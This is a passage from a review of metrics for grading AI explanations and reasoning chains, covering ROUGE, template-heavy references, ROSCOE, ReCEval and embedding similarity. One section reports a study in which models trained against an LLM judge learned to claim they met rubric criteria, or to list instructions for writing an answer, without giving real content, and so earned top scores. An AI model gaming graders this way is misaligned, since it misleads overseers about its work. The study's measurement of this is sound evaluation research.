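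Many developers now use language models as graders. The industry practitioners interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) said automated judges are almost always their default for open-ended text, because human annotation is too slow. They and the academics in the study also found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

Any new comparison with human ratings should include explanation length as a simple baseline. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), which studies explanations of recommendations, word count alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.458 with human ratings and 0.506 with ratings by language models. No metric in the e-ViL table reached 0.458, even on VQA-X, though the datasets are too different for a direct comparison.

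## High scores from templated wording: ScienceQA, ELI5 and stock phrases

Narang and colleagues suspected that their model scored well because it had learned how the references were worded. Learning the wording raises scores most when many references contain the same sentences. A model can then get most of its score by reproducing those sentences, even if it gets wrong the few words that determine the answer.

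### Multimodal-CoT: close to the references, worse at answering

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a dataset of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science lessons. About half come with an image. Most come with a lecture, which gives general background, and an explanation, which gives the reasons for the answer.

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two small networks on these questions. The first reads the question, its context and the options, and writes a reasoning chain. The second reads the same input plus the chain, and picks an answer. The researchers scored the chains with ROUGE-L (multiplied by 100) and the answers by accuracy.

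| What the networks used | ROUGE-L of the chain | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no reasoning chain | none | 81.63% |
| Text only, with a chain | 90.73 | 78.57% |
| Text and image captions, with a chain | 90.88 | 79.37% |
| Text and image features, with a chain | 93.46 | 85.31% |

The text-only chains were very close to the references, but the model answered better without them. With 4,241 test questions, a drop of three points is too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues then examined 50 randomly chosen wrong answers and found that 28 of the chains (56%) contained invented details. The first network produced these details because it had no access to the image they described. The second network had probably learned to rely on such details, because it was trained only on reference chains.

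Captions helped little, since a short caption leaves out most of an image. Image features, the vectors a vision network computes from the picture, helped much more and corrected 17 of the 28 errors. Most of this gain seems to come from better chains, because without a chain the image features raised accuracy only from 81.63% to 82.62%.

ROUGE-L ranked the three kinds of chain correctly. Adding image features closed 29% of the gap to a perfect ROUGE-L score and eliminated a similar share of the wrong answers, 31%. The metric therefore has some use for comparing versions of one system. But a score of 90.73 looks nearly perfect, and a developer couldn't tell from it that the chains are doing harm.

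### Why one decisive word weighs so little

One question asks whether two magnets in a picture will attract or repel. According to the reference, the north pole of one magnet is closest to the south pole of the other, poles that are different attract, and so the magnets will attract. According to the text-only model's output, the south pole of one is closest to the south pole of the other, poles that are the same repel, and so the magnets will repel. The two texts have 46 and 47 words, and their longest common subsequence has 42, so ROUGE-L is 84/93, or about 0.90.

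The model's only real mistake was to write "south" instead of "north". Everything after that follows correctly, so the chain is valid but ungrounded. If a text of n words differs from the reference by one substituted word, the longest common subsequence has n − 1 words and ROUGE-L is (n − 1)/n. The substitution lowers the score by 1/n, whichever word it is. In a 46-word text, that is about two points out of 100, and writing "nearest" instead of "closest" would lower the score by the same amount.

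Including the lecture makes the penalty even smaller. *Enhancing Semantics in Multimodal Chain of Thought via Soft Negative Sampling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study on ScienceQA, defines the chain as the lecture followed by the explanation. Lectures average 125 words and explanations 48. Adding a correct 125-word lecture before both magnet texts would raise ROUGE-L from 0.90 to 0.97. With average lengths, a candidate could copy the lecture, write an explanation that shares no words with the reference, and still score about 0.72.

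Copying the lecture is easy because the references reuse the same lectures. Of the 21,208 questions, 17,798 have a lecture, but only 261 of the lectures are different, so each is used for 68 questions on average. Lu and colleagues took the material from an online learning site and split the questions randomly into training, validation and test sets, so nearly every lecture a model has to write in the test will have appeared in training, usually many times.

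They give no such count for the explanations, but these can be formulaic too. One question asks which city is marked on a map. The reference names Las Vegas and lists three other cities as gray circles. Even with image features, the model named San Francisco and listed Las Vegas among the gray circles. The two texts have 22 words each and share 21 of them, so ROUGE-1 is 0.95. ROUGE-L is lower, at 0.73, because the cities appear in a different order.

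The lectures also do little to improve answer accuracy. Lu and colleagues gave reference texts to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It answered 73.97% of the questions correctly without any reference text, 73.59% with the reference lecture, and 94.03% with the reference explanation. The last figure is high partly because explanations often state the answer. Lectures still make up more than 70% of the words in an average chain.

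Human ratings of ScienceQA explanations support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-3, prompted with two worked examples, with UnifiedQA, a much smaller model they had trained on the dataset. Three crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each explanation was relevant, correct and complete.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Sentence cosine | Correct | Relevant, correct and complete |
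|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, trained on ScienceQA | 0.714 | 0.370 | 0.811 | 76.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, shown two examples | 0.323 | 0.052 | 0.595 | 78.8% | 65.2% |

UnifiedQA had more than twice GPT-3's ROUGE-L score and seven times its BLEU-4 score, but raters judged slightly fewer of its explanations correct and clearly fewer complete. UnifiedQA also scored higher on cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, so comparing vectors did not remove the advantage of familiar wording. This compares only two models, but one would expect a difference in training on the references to produce such a result.

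The usual training objective has a similar weakness. It rewards a model for giving each word of the reference a high probability, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a chain with one wrong word can still score very well. They made altered copies of the reference chains, for example by reversing a direction, changing a number or a unit, or inserting "not", and trained the model to keep its own chains closer to the originals than to the altered copies. Their model reached 87.46% accuracy, compared with 84.91% for Multimodal-CoT at the same size. They still used ROUGE-L to choose which saved version of the chain-writing network to keep.

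### Templates among the e-SNLI references

People also write stock text, and it can end up in the references. When Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI, many crowdworkers just joined the premise and the hypothesis with a connecting phrase, which asserts the label without giving a reason for it. The researchers therefore compiled a list of templates to filter out. The table shows most of them, without near-duplicates, with P for the premise and H for the hypothesis.

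| Label | Templates |
|---|---|
| Any | "H"; "H P"; "There is P"; "There is H"; "Sentence 2 states H. Sentence 1 is stating P" |
| Entailment | "P implies H"; "If P then H"; "P would imply H"; "If P it means H"; "H is a rephrasing of P"; "H is a less specific rephrasing of P"; "P can also be said as H"; "H is same as P"; "H is a synonym of P"; "In both sentences H"; "This clarifies that H" |
| Neutral | "Just because P doesn't mean H"; "The fact that P doesn't mean H"; "The fact that P does not imply H"; "The fact that P does not always mean H" |
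| Contradiction | "In sentence 1 P while in sentence 2 H"; "It can either be P or H"; "It cannot be H if P"; "Either P or H"; "P and other H"; "H after P" |

For each explanation, they filled in the templates with the actual sentences and computed the edit distance between the explanation and each template. Edit distance is usually the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If the distance to any template was below 10, they had the explanation rewritten. This affected 11% of the dataset, or more than 60,000 explanations.

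The filter catches only texts that are almost exact copies of a template. One of the dataset's showcase examples has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". The reference explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This is close to the template "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", but it passes the filter because leaving out the orange vest alone takes more than ten character deletions.

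A reference like this gives the template a high score. The full "P implies H" text for this example has 18 words and shares 9 with the 12-word reference, in the same order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.60. An explanation that adds a reason, such as "Someone leaning over a vehicle rests against it", scores 0.30 on both. The collection rules probably made this worse, because workers had to reuse at least half of their highlighted words with the same spelling. A candidate that copies the sentences will therefore match many of the references' words.

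The filter also left a good deal of formulaic text behind. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, the original list had 56 templates, and later work by Camburu's group found that the explanations still largely followed 28 templates after the rewriting, such as "X is another form of Y". Templates aren't always a fault. With the right X and Y, that sentence may be all the reason an entailment needs, and Wiegreffe and Marasović advise dataset builders to accept a fixed structure where it comes naturally from the task. But matching a template's fixed words raises an overlap score even when X and Y, which contain the reason, are wrong.

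Human graders can tell a correct explanation from one that only repeats stock wording. Camburu and colleagues trained two models that saw the hypothesis but not the premise. One predicted labels and got 66 of 100 right, because certain words in the hypothesis indicate the label. The other wrote explanations for the same 100 items, and these scored only 6.83 out of 100 when graded by hand.

CoS-E, the set of commonsense explanations with many nonsensical references, had weaker quality controls. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that 529 of its items have the same irrelevant explanation, a sentence about rivers flowing through valleys, probably written by one worker. A model that wrote only this sentence would get a perfect score on all 529.

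### ELI5: repeating the question as an answer

The high-scoring texts on ScienceQA were at least about the question. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested whether a text could score well without answering anything. It used ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has 12 human answers on average, and a candidate's score is its highest ROUGE-L against any one of them.

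They tried two deliberately useless methods. One copies the question five times. The other gives a random answer from the training set, which has the style of an ELI5 answer but is about something else. The RAG and BART + DPR systems in the table below look up documents and then write an answer.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
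| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| System by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 | not available |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems on the validation set and RAG on the test set. It works because the question contains names and terms that a real answer will also use, and because longer texts tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores on this dataset. ROUGE-L counts words in order, so each further copy of the question gives common words another chance to match something later in the answer. A random answer can score well even when it is about a different topic. For a question about shielding electronics, a random answer about fast lanes scored 19.4, and a real human answer scored 18.6.

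Krishna and colleagues' system topped the public leaderboard, and on the validation set it outscored the longest human answers. They then showed people a question with the system's answer and a human answer in random order. In 203 comparisons, people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties. In interviews, raters said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually went off topic.

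The human answers may score somewhat too low here. Reddit users can read existing answers before writing and may choose to say something different, so their answers probably overlap less than independent ones would. That makes 21.2 a poor estimate of what a good answer should score, but it doesn't justify the metric's score for the copied question, which no reader would accept as an answer.

Length probably accounts for part of the system's lead. Its answers averaged 187 words, and truncating them lowered their ROUGE-L. The documents it retrieved account for almost none of the lead. When Krishna and colleagues replaced them with random Wikipedia paragraphs, ROUGE-L went from 24.42 to 24.20. Raters had no strong preference between the two versions either, so the small change in ROUGE-L was consistent with their judgments. But anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have assumed that the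 system was using its documents.

### Model judges can reward the claim instead of the content

Developers who use language models as graders can give them a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. For a question about the acidity of water, one criterion is that the response says pure water's pH changes with temperature. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

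Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The judge needs no reference text and can accept any wording, but it can also credit an answer for something the answer only claims to contain.

Wang, Shi and colleagues described this in *OPD Before RL* (October 2026). They trained small models on science questions in two ways. In the first, the model began by imitating complete answers from a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubric and had been told to maximize the score. In the second, the model wrote its own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. In both cases, they then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with rubric scores from the same judge, Qwen3-32B, as the reward.

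The models that had imitated complete answers increasingly praised their own responses. One task asked for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a physics formula for the probability of each state of a system. The response stated that it presented the count, the partition function and the final distribution, was at least 7,000 words long, and met the rubric criteria, but it contained no derivation. The judge gave it 1.000, and gave 0.648 to a response from the other method that wrote out formulas.

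After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first method's responses and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, this time with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the passage that satisfied each content criterion. A script then removed credit where the quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

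| Training before reinforcement learning | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Most of the fall came from the judge's new instructions, which alone lowered the score from 0.830 to 0.422. The judge could evidently detect the missing content when instructed to check for it. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight sampled responses had originally received full marks, so those scores could not train the model to prefer one response over another.

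The small change in the second row doesn't show that the stricter grading is fair to honest answers, because hardly any of those responses went through it. Some of the fall in the first row could therefore come from the judge having become too strict, but probably not most of it, given how little the quoted responses contain.

The instruction to maximize the score may have led the teacher to include such claims in its answers, which the model could then copy. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues asked the teacher only for a complete answer, and the model learned instead to list instructions for writing an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote an outline that told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications. The judge gave this 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a rule that looked for lists of such instructions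 flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate practical advice, so not every flagged response was an example of this behavior.

A stronger judge might have caught both tricks, as Qwen3-32B is far from the best model now available. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that model judges can give credit to stock openings that contain no reasoning, at rates that vary widely between judges.

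The first method doesn't always end this badly. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, grade every response using strict instructions of this kind. On the science questions, the larger of their two Qwen models scored 0.815 after imitating complete answers and 0.829 after matching probabilities. A model that mostly wrote empty claims could hardly have scored 0.815 under that grading. How often a model writes them probably depends on the run and on how long training lasts.

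## Reasoning chains with planted errors: the ROSCOE experiments

When a metric disagrees with human ratings, the ratings may be partly wrong. Planting an error in a correct reasoning chain avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows which version is worse. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) used this method in *ROSCOE* to compare overlap and embedding-similarity metrics with 18 scores of their own, also called ROSCOE.

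The ROSCOE experiments used six datasets of human-written reasoning chains on science, logic, common sense and mathematics, with half of the chains altered by fixed rules. Five expert annotators also marked the errors in 965 model-written chains from five other datasets. The table lists the nine types of error, the 12 rules, and how many of the 965 chains contained each type of error.

| Error type | What is wrong | Rules that plant it | Model-written chains |
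|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Something the answer needs is absent | Remove a step | 396 |
| Factuality | A step contradicts the problem | Negate a step; replace a name | 165 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't follow | Shuffle all steps; swap two steps | 159 |
| Redundancy | A step is true but unnecessary | None | 86 |
| Commonsense | A step gets general knowledge wrong | None of its own | 85 |
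| Grammar | The language is faulty | Change a tense, drop a verb or swap words | 31 |
| Hallucination | A step adds wrong or irrelevant information | Insert a step from another chain | 27 |
| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one | Repeat a step | 10 |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | Replace a number; replace an operation; shuffle the numbers; shuffle the operations | 10 |

The four arithmetic rules apply only to the mathematics datasets and can also produce commonsense or factual errors. For example, one problem asks for the total price of two sandwiches at $0.75 each and four cups of pudding at $0.25 each. The correct chain is "0.75 x 2 + 0.25 x 4 = 2.5", and replacing an operation could turn the plus into a minus.

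To measure how well a score separates altered chains from intact ones, Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' D. Take every possible pair of one intact and one altered chain. Somers' D is the share of pairs in which the intact chain scores higher, minus the share in which the altered chain does:

D = (W − L) / N

Here W is the number of pairs in which the intact chain scores higher, L the number in which it scores lower, and N the total number of pairs, including ties. D is 1 if the intact chain always scores higher, near 0 if the scores are random, and −1 if the damaged chain always scores higher. For ratings from 1 to 5, the same calculation uses all pairs of chains with different ratings. D is Kendall's tau computed without the pairs whose labels are tied.

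### How ROSCOE scores a chain

Most of ROSCOE needs no reference. Its basic operation compares each step with the sentences of the problem. If h is the vector of a step and s₁ to s_T are the vectors of the problem's sentences, the step's alignment is

a(h) = (1 + maxⱼ cos(h, sⱼ)) / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the average alignment of all steps. It uses BERTScore's precision formula, with steps and sentences in place of tokens, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Informativeness-Step averages this with the alignment in the other direction, from each sentence of the problem to its closest step. Info-Chain compares one vector for the whole chain with one for the whole problem.

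A chain that only copied the problem would get a perfect 1 on all three scores, because every vector would have an exact match. This is the same weakness that let copied questions score well on ELI5.

The repetition scores are based on the two most similar steps in a chain and are lower when those steps are close. Two further scores use a network trained on natural language inference, the task behind e-SNLI. One is 1 minus the highest probability that any step contradicts an earlier step. The other is calculated the same way for contradictions between a step and the problem. Both use the maximum because one contradiction can ruin an argument. The last three scores measure the quality of the language. One is the average output of a grammar classifier, and two use perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2, an early language model, predicts the text.

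Thirteen of the 18 scores are embedding similarities. Applying them step by step can show where a chain departs from the problem, but they don't detect differences in meaning that the embeddings don't capture, including some reversals.

### Comparing with the problem and comparing with a reference

On MATH, a set of competition problems, ROUGE-L had a Somers' D of 0.156 and BERTScore 0.124, while the best ROSCOE score reached 0.949. If there are no ties, these values mean that the metrics score the intact chain above the one with planted errors in about 58%, 56% and 97% of pairs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for which annotators had marked real errors, the values were 0.252, 0.235 and 0.638.

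These figures are weaker evidence against overlap metrics than they seem, because they come from an unusual use of those metrics. The main tables compare each chain with the problem statement. This comparison is fair when no reference solution exists, as in the cases ROSCOE is meant for. But people normally use ROUGE-L and BERTScore to compare a solution with a reference solution, and a problem statement contains few of the calculations that a good solution needs.

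In the appendix results that use references, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all reach 1.000 on all six datasets with planted errors. This is no evidence in their favour either, because the reference is the intact chain itself. As Golovneva and colleagues explain, the test compares the intact chain's similarity to itself with an altered copy's similarity to it, so any change that lowers the score even slightly counts as a detection.

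BLEU would pass this test on the Rex fallacy, since the fallacy scores 0.85 and the reference 1.00. The fallacy scored higher than the valid proof by contradiction only because that proof used different words, and the experiment includes no correct chains worded differently from the reference.

Even on this easy test, ROUGE-L misses some errors. On MATH it gets 1.000 when the rule replaces a number, but 0.000 when the rule replaces or shuffles operations. Common implementations of ROUGE delete symbols such as "+" before counting, which makes the two chains identical. This is a likelier cause than the one Golovneva and colleagues give, that n-gram scores miss small changes, because ROUGE-L detects a replaced number, which is just as small a change.

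The GSM8K chains are a better test of overlap with a reference. Models wrote these chains and people wrote the references, so even a good chain differs from its reference. These are the Somers' D values for overall quality and for two of the more common errors:

| Compared with | Score | Overall quality | Missing step | Logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | ROUGE-L | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.120 |
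| Problem | BERTScore | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.138 |
| Problem | Best ROSCOE score | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.219 |
| Reference | ROUGE-L | 0.591 | 0.730 | 0.575 |
| Reference | BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.627 | 0.483 |
| Reference | Best ROSCOE score | 0.806 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

ROUGE-L with a reference does much better than any ROSCOE score without one. This is some of the strongest item-level evidence for an overlap metric on reasoning text. The best ROSCOE scores in the last row are also embedding similarities.

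One reason for the correlation is probably that grade-school problems have few sensible solution paths, so a chain with different numbers is usually wrong. The reference also contains the correct answer, and the quality scale runs from "incomprehensible and wrong" to "clear and correct". The tables have no baseline that only checks the final answer, so it is hard to know how much the rest of the reference adds. Each chain also seems to answer a different problem, so easy problems with short, predictable solutions may account for part of the correlation.

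The result does not hold on e-SNLI, where several reasons can be correct. On 151 e-SNLI chains, ROUGE-L against the reference had a Somers' D of only 0.227 for overall quality. For logic errors it was −0.351, so a chain with a logic error outscored one without in about two-thirds of pairs. Only 17 of the chains had a logic error, but ROUGE-L did not detect them.

### Planted errors and real errors

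Each figure in the main tables is the highest value over all error types, so figures in the same column may reflect the ability to detect different errors. On MATH, ROSCOE's 0.949 is for repeated steps, while ROUGE-L's 0.156 is for inserted ones. A few lines of code that look for duplicate sentences could find an exact repetition, and the annotators found repetition in only 10 of the 965 model-written chains.

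The GSM8K figures of 0.638 for ROSCOE and 0.252 for ROUGE-L are for different errors. ROSCOE's is for redundancy, which occurs in 13 of 200 chains, and ROUGE-L's is for missing steps, which occur in 81. ROSCOE scores 0.354 on missing steps, so its lead is smaller when both metrics are compared on the same error. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that their reference-free scores do not consistently detect removed steps, even though missing steps were by far the most common error in the chains they annotated.

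Reporting the maximum can also hide a score's very poor results on other types of error. On EQASC, a set of short commonsense explanations, ROSCOE's repetition scores reach a perfect 1.000 for repeated steps. For removed steps, the same scores have a D of −1.000, which means the damaged explanation always scores higher, probably because the remaining text is too short to repeat anything. Reporting the maximum makes overlap metrics look better too. ROUGE-L's reported figure for DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, is 0.278, but its figure for redundancy is −0.749. Unnecessary details usually come from the paragraph, so including them increases the overlap.

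Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on the training portions of the same datasets, altered by the same rules, which helped ROSCOE detect the planted errors. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing network, moved the vector of a problem towards that of its correct chain and away from that of an altered copy. The next table shows how this affected Info-Chain on MATH, where all three scores compare the chain with the problem.

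| Alteration | ROUGE-L | Info-Chain before fine-tuning | Info-Chain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an unrelated step | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.588 |
| Remove a step | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.216 |
| Shuffle the steps | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.746 |
| Negate a step | 0.023 | 0.180 | 0.777 |
| Replace a number | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.698 |
| Replace an operation | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.757 |
| Shuffle the numbers | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.524 |

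Before fine-tuning, Info-Chain was hardly better than ROUGE-L at detecting changed calculations. Exposure to the datasets can't fully explain the gain, because a BARTScore baseline that Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned on them scored no higher than 0.128 on MATH. The contrast with altered copies during fine-tuning probably contributed most. This makes the fine-tuned Info-Chain more a trained detector of these 12 alterations than a general measure of similarity.

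The detector did not work on real errors. On the GSM8K chains, the fine-tuned Info-Chain had a D of 0.097 for overall quality and 0.103 for logic errors, and neither value was statistically significant. GSM8K was not among the datasets used for fine-tuning, so the poor result may be due to the change of dataset as well as the change in the type of error.

A developer who wants to reject bad chains also needs a cutoff, and no single cutoff worked across datasets. Within one dataset, altered and intact chains usually had well-separated scores. But a cutoff of about 0.95 on Info-Chain, which would catch repeated steps in the science explanations of EntailmentBank, would reject nearly all of EQASC, including the intact chains. Golovneva and colleagues found that the baseline metrics' scores also shifted between datasets. Developers therefore need to calibrate such scores on labelled chains from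 each new dataset, which reduces the advantage of an automatic metric.

### ReCEval: does each step follow, and does it help?

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, treat a reasoning chain as an informal proof and score each step for correctness (whether it follows) and informativeness (whether it brings the reader closer to the answer). Neither score uses a reference at scoring time.

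One example step states that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, then concludes that both are planets. Nearly all of its words come from the problem, so it would probably get a high similarity score. ReCEval splits the step into premises and a conclusion, then uses a natural language inference model to estimate the probability that the premises imply the conclusion, which should be low here. A second calculation checks whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or an earlier conclusion.

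Informativeness compares how probable a language model finds the answer with and without the step:

gain = log P(answer | earlier steps and this step) − log P(answer | earlier steps)

If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A step that repeats an earlier one should barely change the probability, so its gain should be near zero. The formula uses the answer the chain reaches, whether or not it is correct, so a step that raises the probability of a wrong answer also counts as informative.

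Each measure gives a chain the score of its worst step. This makes sense for correctness but seems harsh for informativeness. About 27% of the human-written chains that Prasad and colleagues used as their standard of good reasoning had at least one step with no positive gain.

Prasad and colleagues also made the planted errors harder to detect. Many intact steps in EntailmentBank are exact copies of sentences in the problem, so comparing a negated copy with the problem can reveal the error without assessing any inference. They instead altered the intermediate conclusions, which the problem doesn't state. They also added paraphrased repetitions and irrelevant sentences. The table gives Somers' D for each error. The ReCEval score is correctness in the first three rows and informativeness in the last three.

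| Planted error | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Best ROSCOE score | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Negation | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swap | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Exact repetition | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The overlap metrics again compare the chain with the problem, so this table doesn't show how they perform with a reference. On Golovneva and colleagues' own alterations of EntailmentBank, Info-Chain with fine-tuned embeddings had reached 0.955 for negation and 0.672 for swapped steps. On the harder alterations, the group of scores that includes it reached only 0.40 and 0.09. Much of its earlier success apparently depended on how the errors had been planted. ROSCOE's contradiction scores did far better on the harder negations,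 at 0.82.

ReCEval's lead over ROSCOE on real errors is small. For the overall quality of GSM8K chains, Prasad and colleagues report 0.36 for ReCEval and 0.28 for the best ROSCOE score. But they used only the fine-tuned embeddings for ROSCOE's similarity scores, and Golovneva and colleagues had reached 0.32 with embeddings they had not fine-tuned. On DROP, Prasad and colleagues report 0.22 for ReCEval and 0.20 for the best ROSCOE score, but their comparison leaves out ROSCOE's grammar score, which also reaches 0.22. A metric that analyses inferences should do better than a grammar checker, although fewer than a fifth of the DROP chains have more than one step to analyse.

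Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the scores could help pick an answer. They had FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google language model, write 20 chains for each GSM8K problem, and chose the chain that the scores ranked highest. Accuracy was 20.5% with both ReCEval scores and 19.0% with the best combination of ROSCOE scores, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote a single chain by always choosing the most probable next word. The results table does not include a vote among the 20 answers, a simple method that needs no metric.

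### The same scores on newer models

Researchers still use both sets of scores. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026), for example, compares a new method with existing ones, including ROSCOE and ReCEval. But the more recent evidence gives little reason to trust ROSCOE's similarity scores for comparing models.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applied two ROSCOE scores to medical answers from a Qwen model and from versions of it trained further, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning. Averaged over four sets of questions, Faithfulness-Step was 0.781 for all three versions, and Informativeness-Step was 0.781 or 0.782. The study's own measures, which separate medical knowledge from the information each step adds, did differ between the versions. Those measures could be wrong, but a score that never varies by more than 0.002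 between models on the same questions is little use for choosing among them. Faithfulness-Step varied by up to 0.10 between question sets, which is the drift Golovneva and colleagues had warned about.

Better contradiction detection would not solve the problem for models that revise their reasoning as they write. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing metrics are not designed for long chains with hesitation and backtracking. ROSCOE's self-consistency score depends on the most contradictory pair of steps, so a chain that corrects an earlier mistake could score worse than one that leaves it uncorrected. Lee and Hockenmaier also report that an off-the-shelf inference model judged agreement with the given information well but was more than ten points less accurate than prompted language models at judging validity. This is one reason for the move to models and programs built to check steps.

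ROSCOE results can look more impressive than they are. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reports that post-processed reasoning chains beat the raw chains on four ROSCOE scores in all eight settings, and presents this as evidence that the processed steps are better grounded and read better. Two of the four scores measure grammar and perplexity. On the GSM8K chains that experts rated in 2022, both correlated negatively with overall quality (−0.134 for grammar and −0.332 for the perplexity of the whole chain), so chains that scored as more fluent tended to be rated worse. The third is the alignment score, which would also rise if processing made the steps repeat more of the problem. Only the fourth, the probability that a step contradicts the problem, tests for a logical fault, and a chain can agree with every sentence of the problem and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

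## Embedding similarity and reversed meaning

Researchers introduced embedding-similarity metrics to give credit for paraphrase, and the studies with human ratings suggest that these metrics help a little. A metric for reasoning must also give a lower score when a small edit reverses what a text says. Some embeddings register such reversals, but a plain cosine score usually responds much more to how many words have changed.

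### Why a reversal can score higher than a restatement

Software developers use cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited several of these checks, each of which compares the cosine with a fixed cutoff. One tool accepts an answer as correct at 0.8 or above, and another discards a document as redundant at 0.95. A third, called a drift guard, compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60.

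Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes fewer changes than restating it, which is a problem for these checks. Frias measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. Reversals averaged about 0.72 with their originals, and full restatements about 0.06. One instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" reverses it. If nothing else changes, the two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, for an index of 0.83. Their cosine similarity was 0.96.

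*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a negated sentence scores as more similar to the original than a harmless edit does. The original is a long sentence saying that additional funding may be available for grants to Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

*Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) shows that the same thing can happen with scientific claims. Researchers wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine, each in a different formulation. They then wrote three flawed versions of each in nearly the same words. The embeddings grouped the statements by wording more than by correctness. This was a toy set of 20 short statements, but a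 grader of physics explanations would have to make similar distinctions.

### A deployed check that caught none of 56 errors

The drift guard was part of a working system, so Frias could test it as its developers had set it up. The test used 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 that preserved it. The guard approved all 71 rewrites. The broken instructions all had cosines of at least 0.83, far above the cutoff of 0.60.

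A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped. A standard way to see this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates two groups whatever the cutoff. Here it is the share of pairs of one faithful and one broken rewrite in which the faithful one scores higher, with ties counted as half. This is Somers' D moved to a scale from 0 to 1:

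AUROC = (D + 1) / 2

A random score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and 0 means that the broken rewrite always scores higher.

On the larger of the two test sets, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.267, so a broken instruction usually scored as more similar to the original than a faithful one did. Negation gave AUROCs of 0.433 and 0.442 on the two sets, but the results were worse for weakening "must" to "should" (0.000 and 0.125) and for changing a quantity or unit (0.160 and 0.067). The quantity and unit result is especially bad for mathematical reasoning, where a single wrong number can ruin a solution.

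### A fairer test, with word overlap held equal

Frias argues that the choice of test texts explains much of why AUROC falls below 0.5, a result that might suggest embeddings represent meaning backwards. If most reversals share many words with the original and most restatements share few, the test can't show whether the embedding responds to meaning or to wording.

Frias therefore built a second set of texts with a two-by-two design. Each original instruction had four kinds of rewrite, which the following made-up examples illustrate for the drug instruction:

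| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Withhold the study drug from every participant who reports chest tightness" | "Anyone with a tight chest must not get this medication" |
| Opposite meaning | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "People whose chests feel tight should get this medication" |

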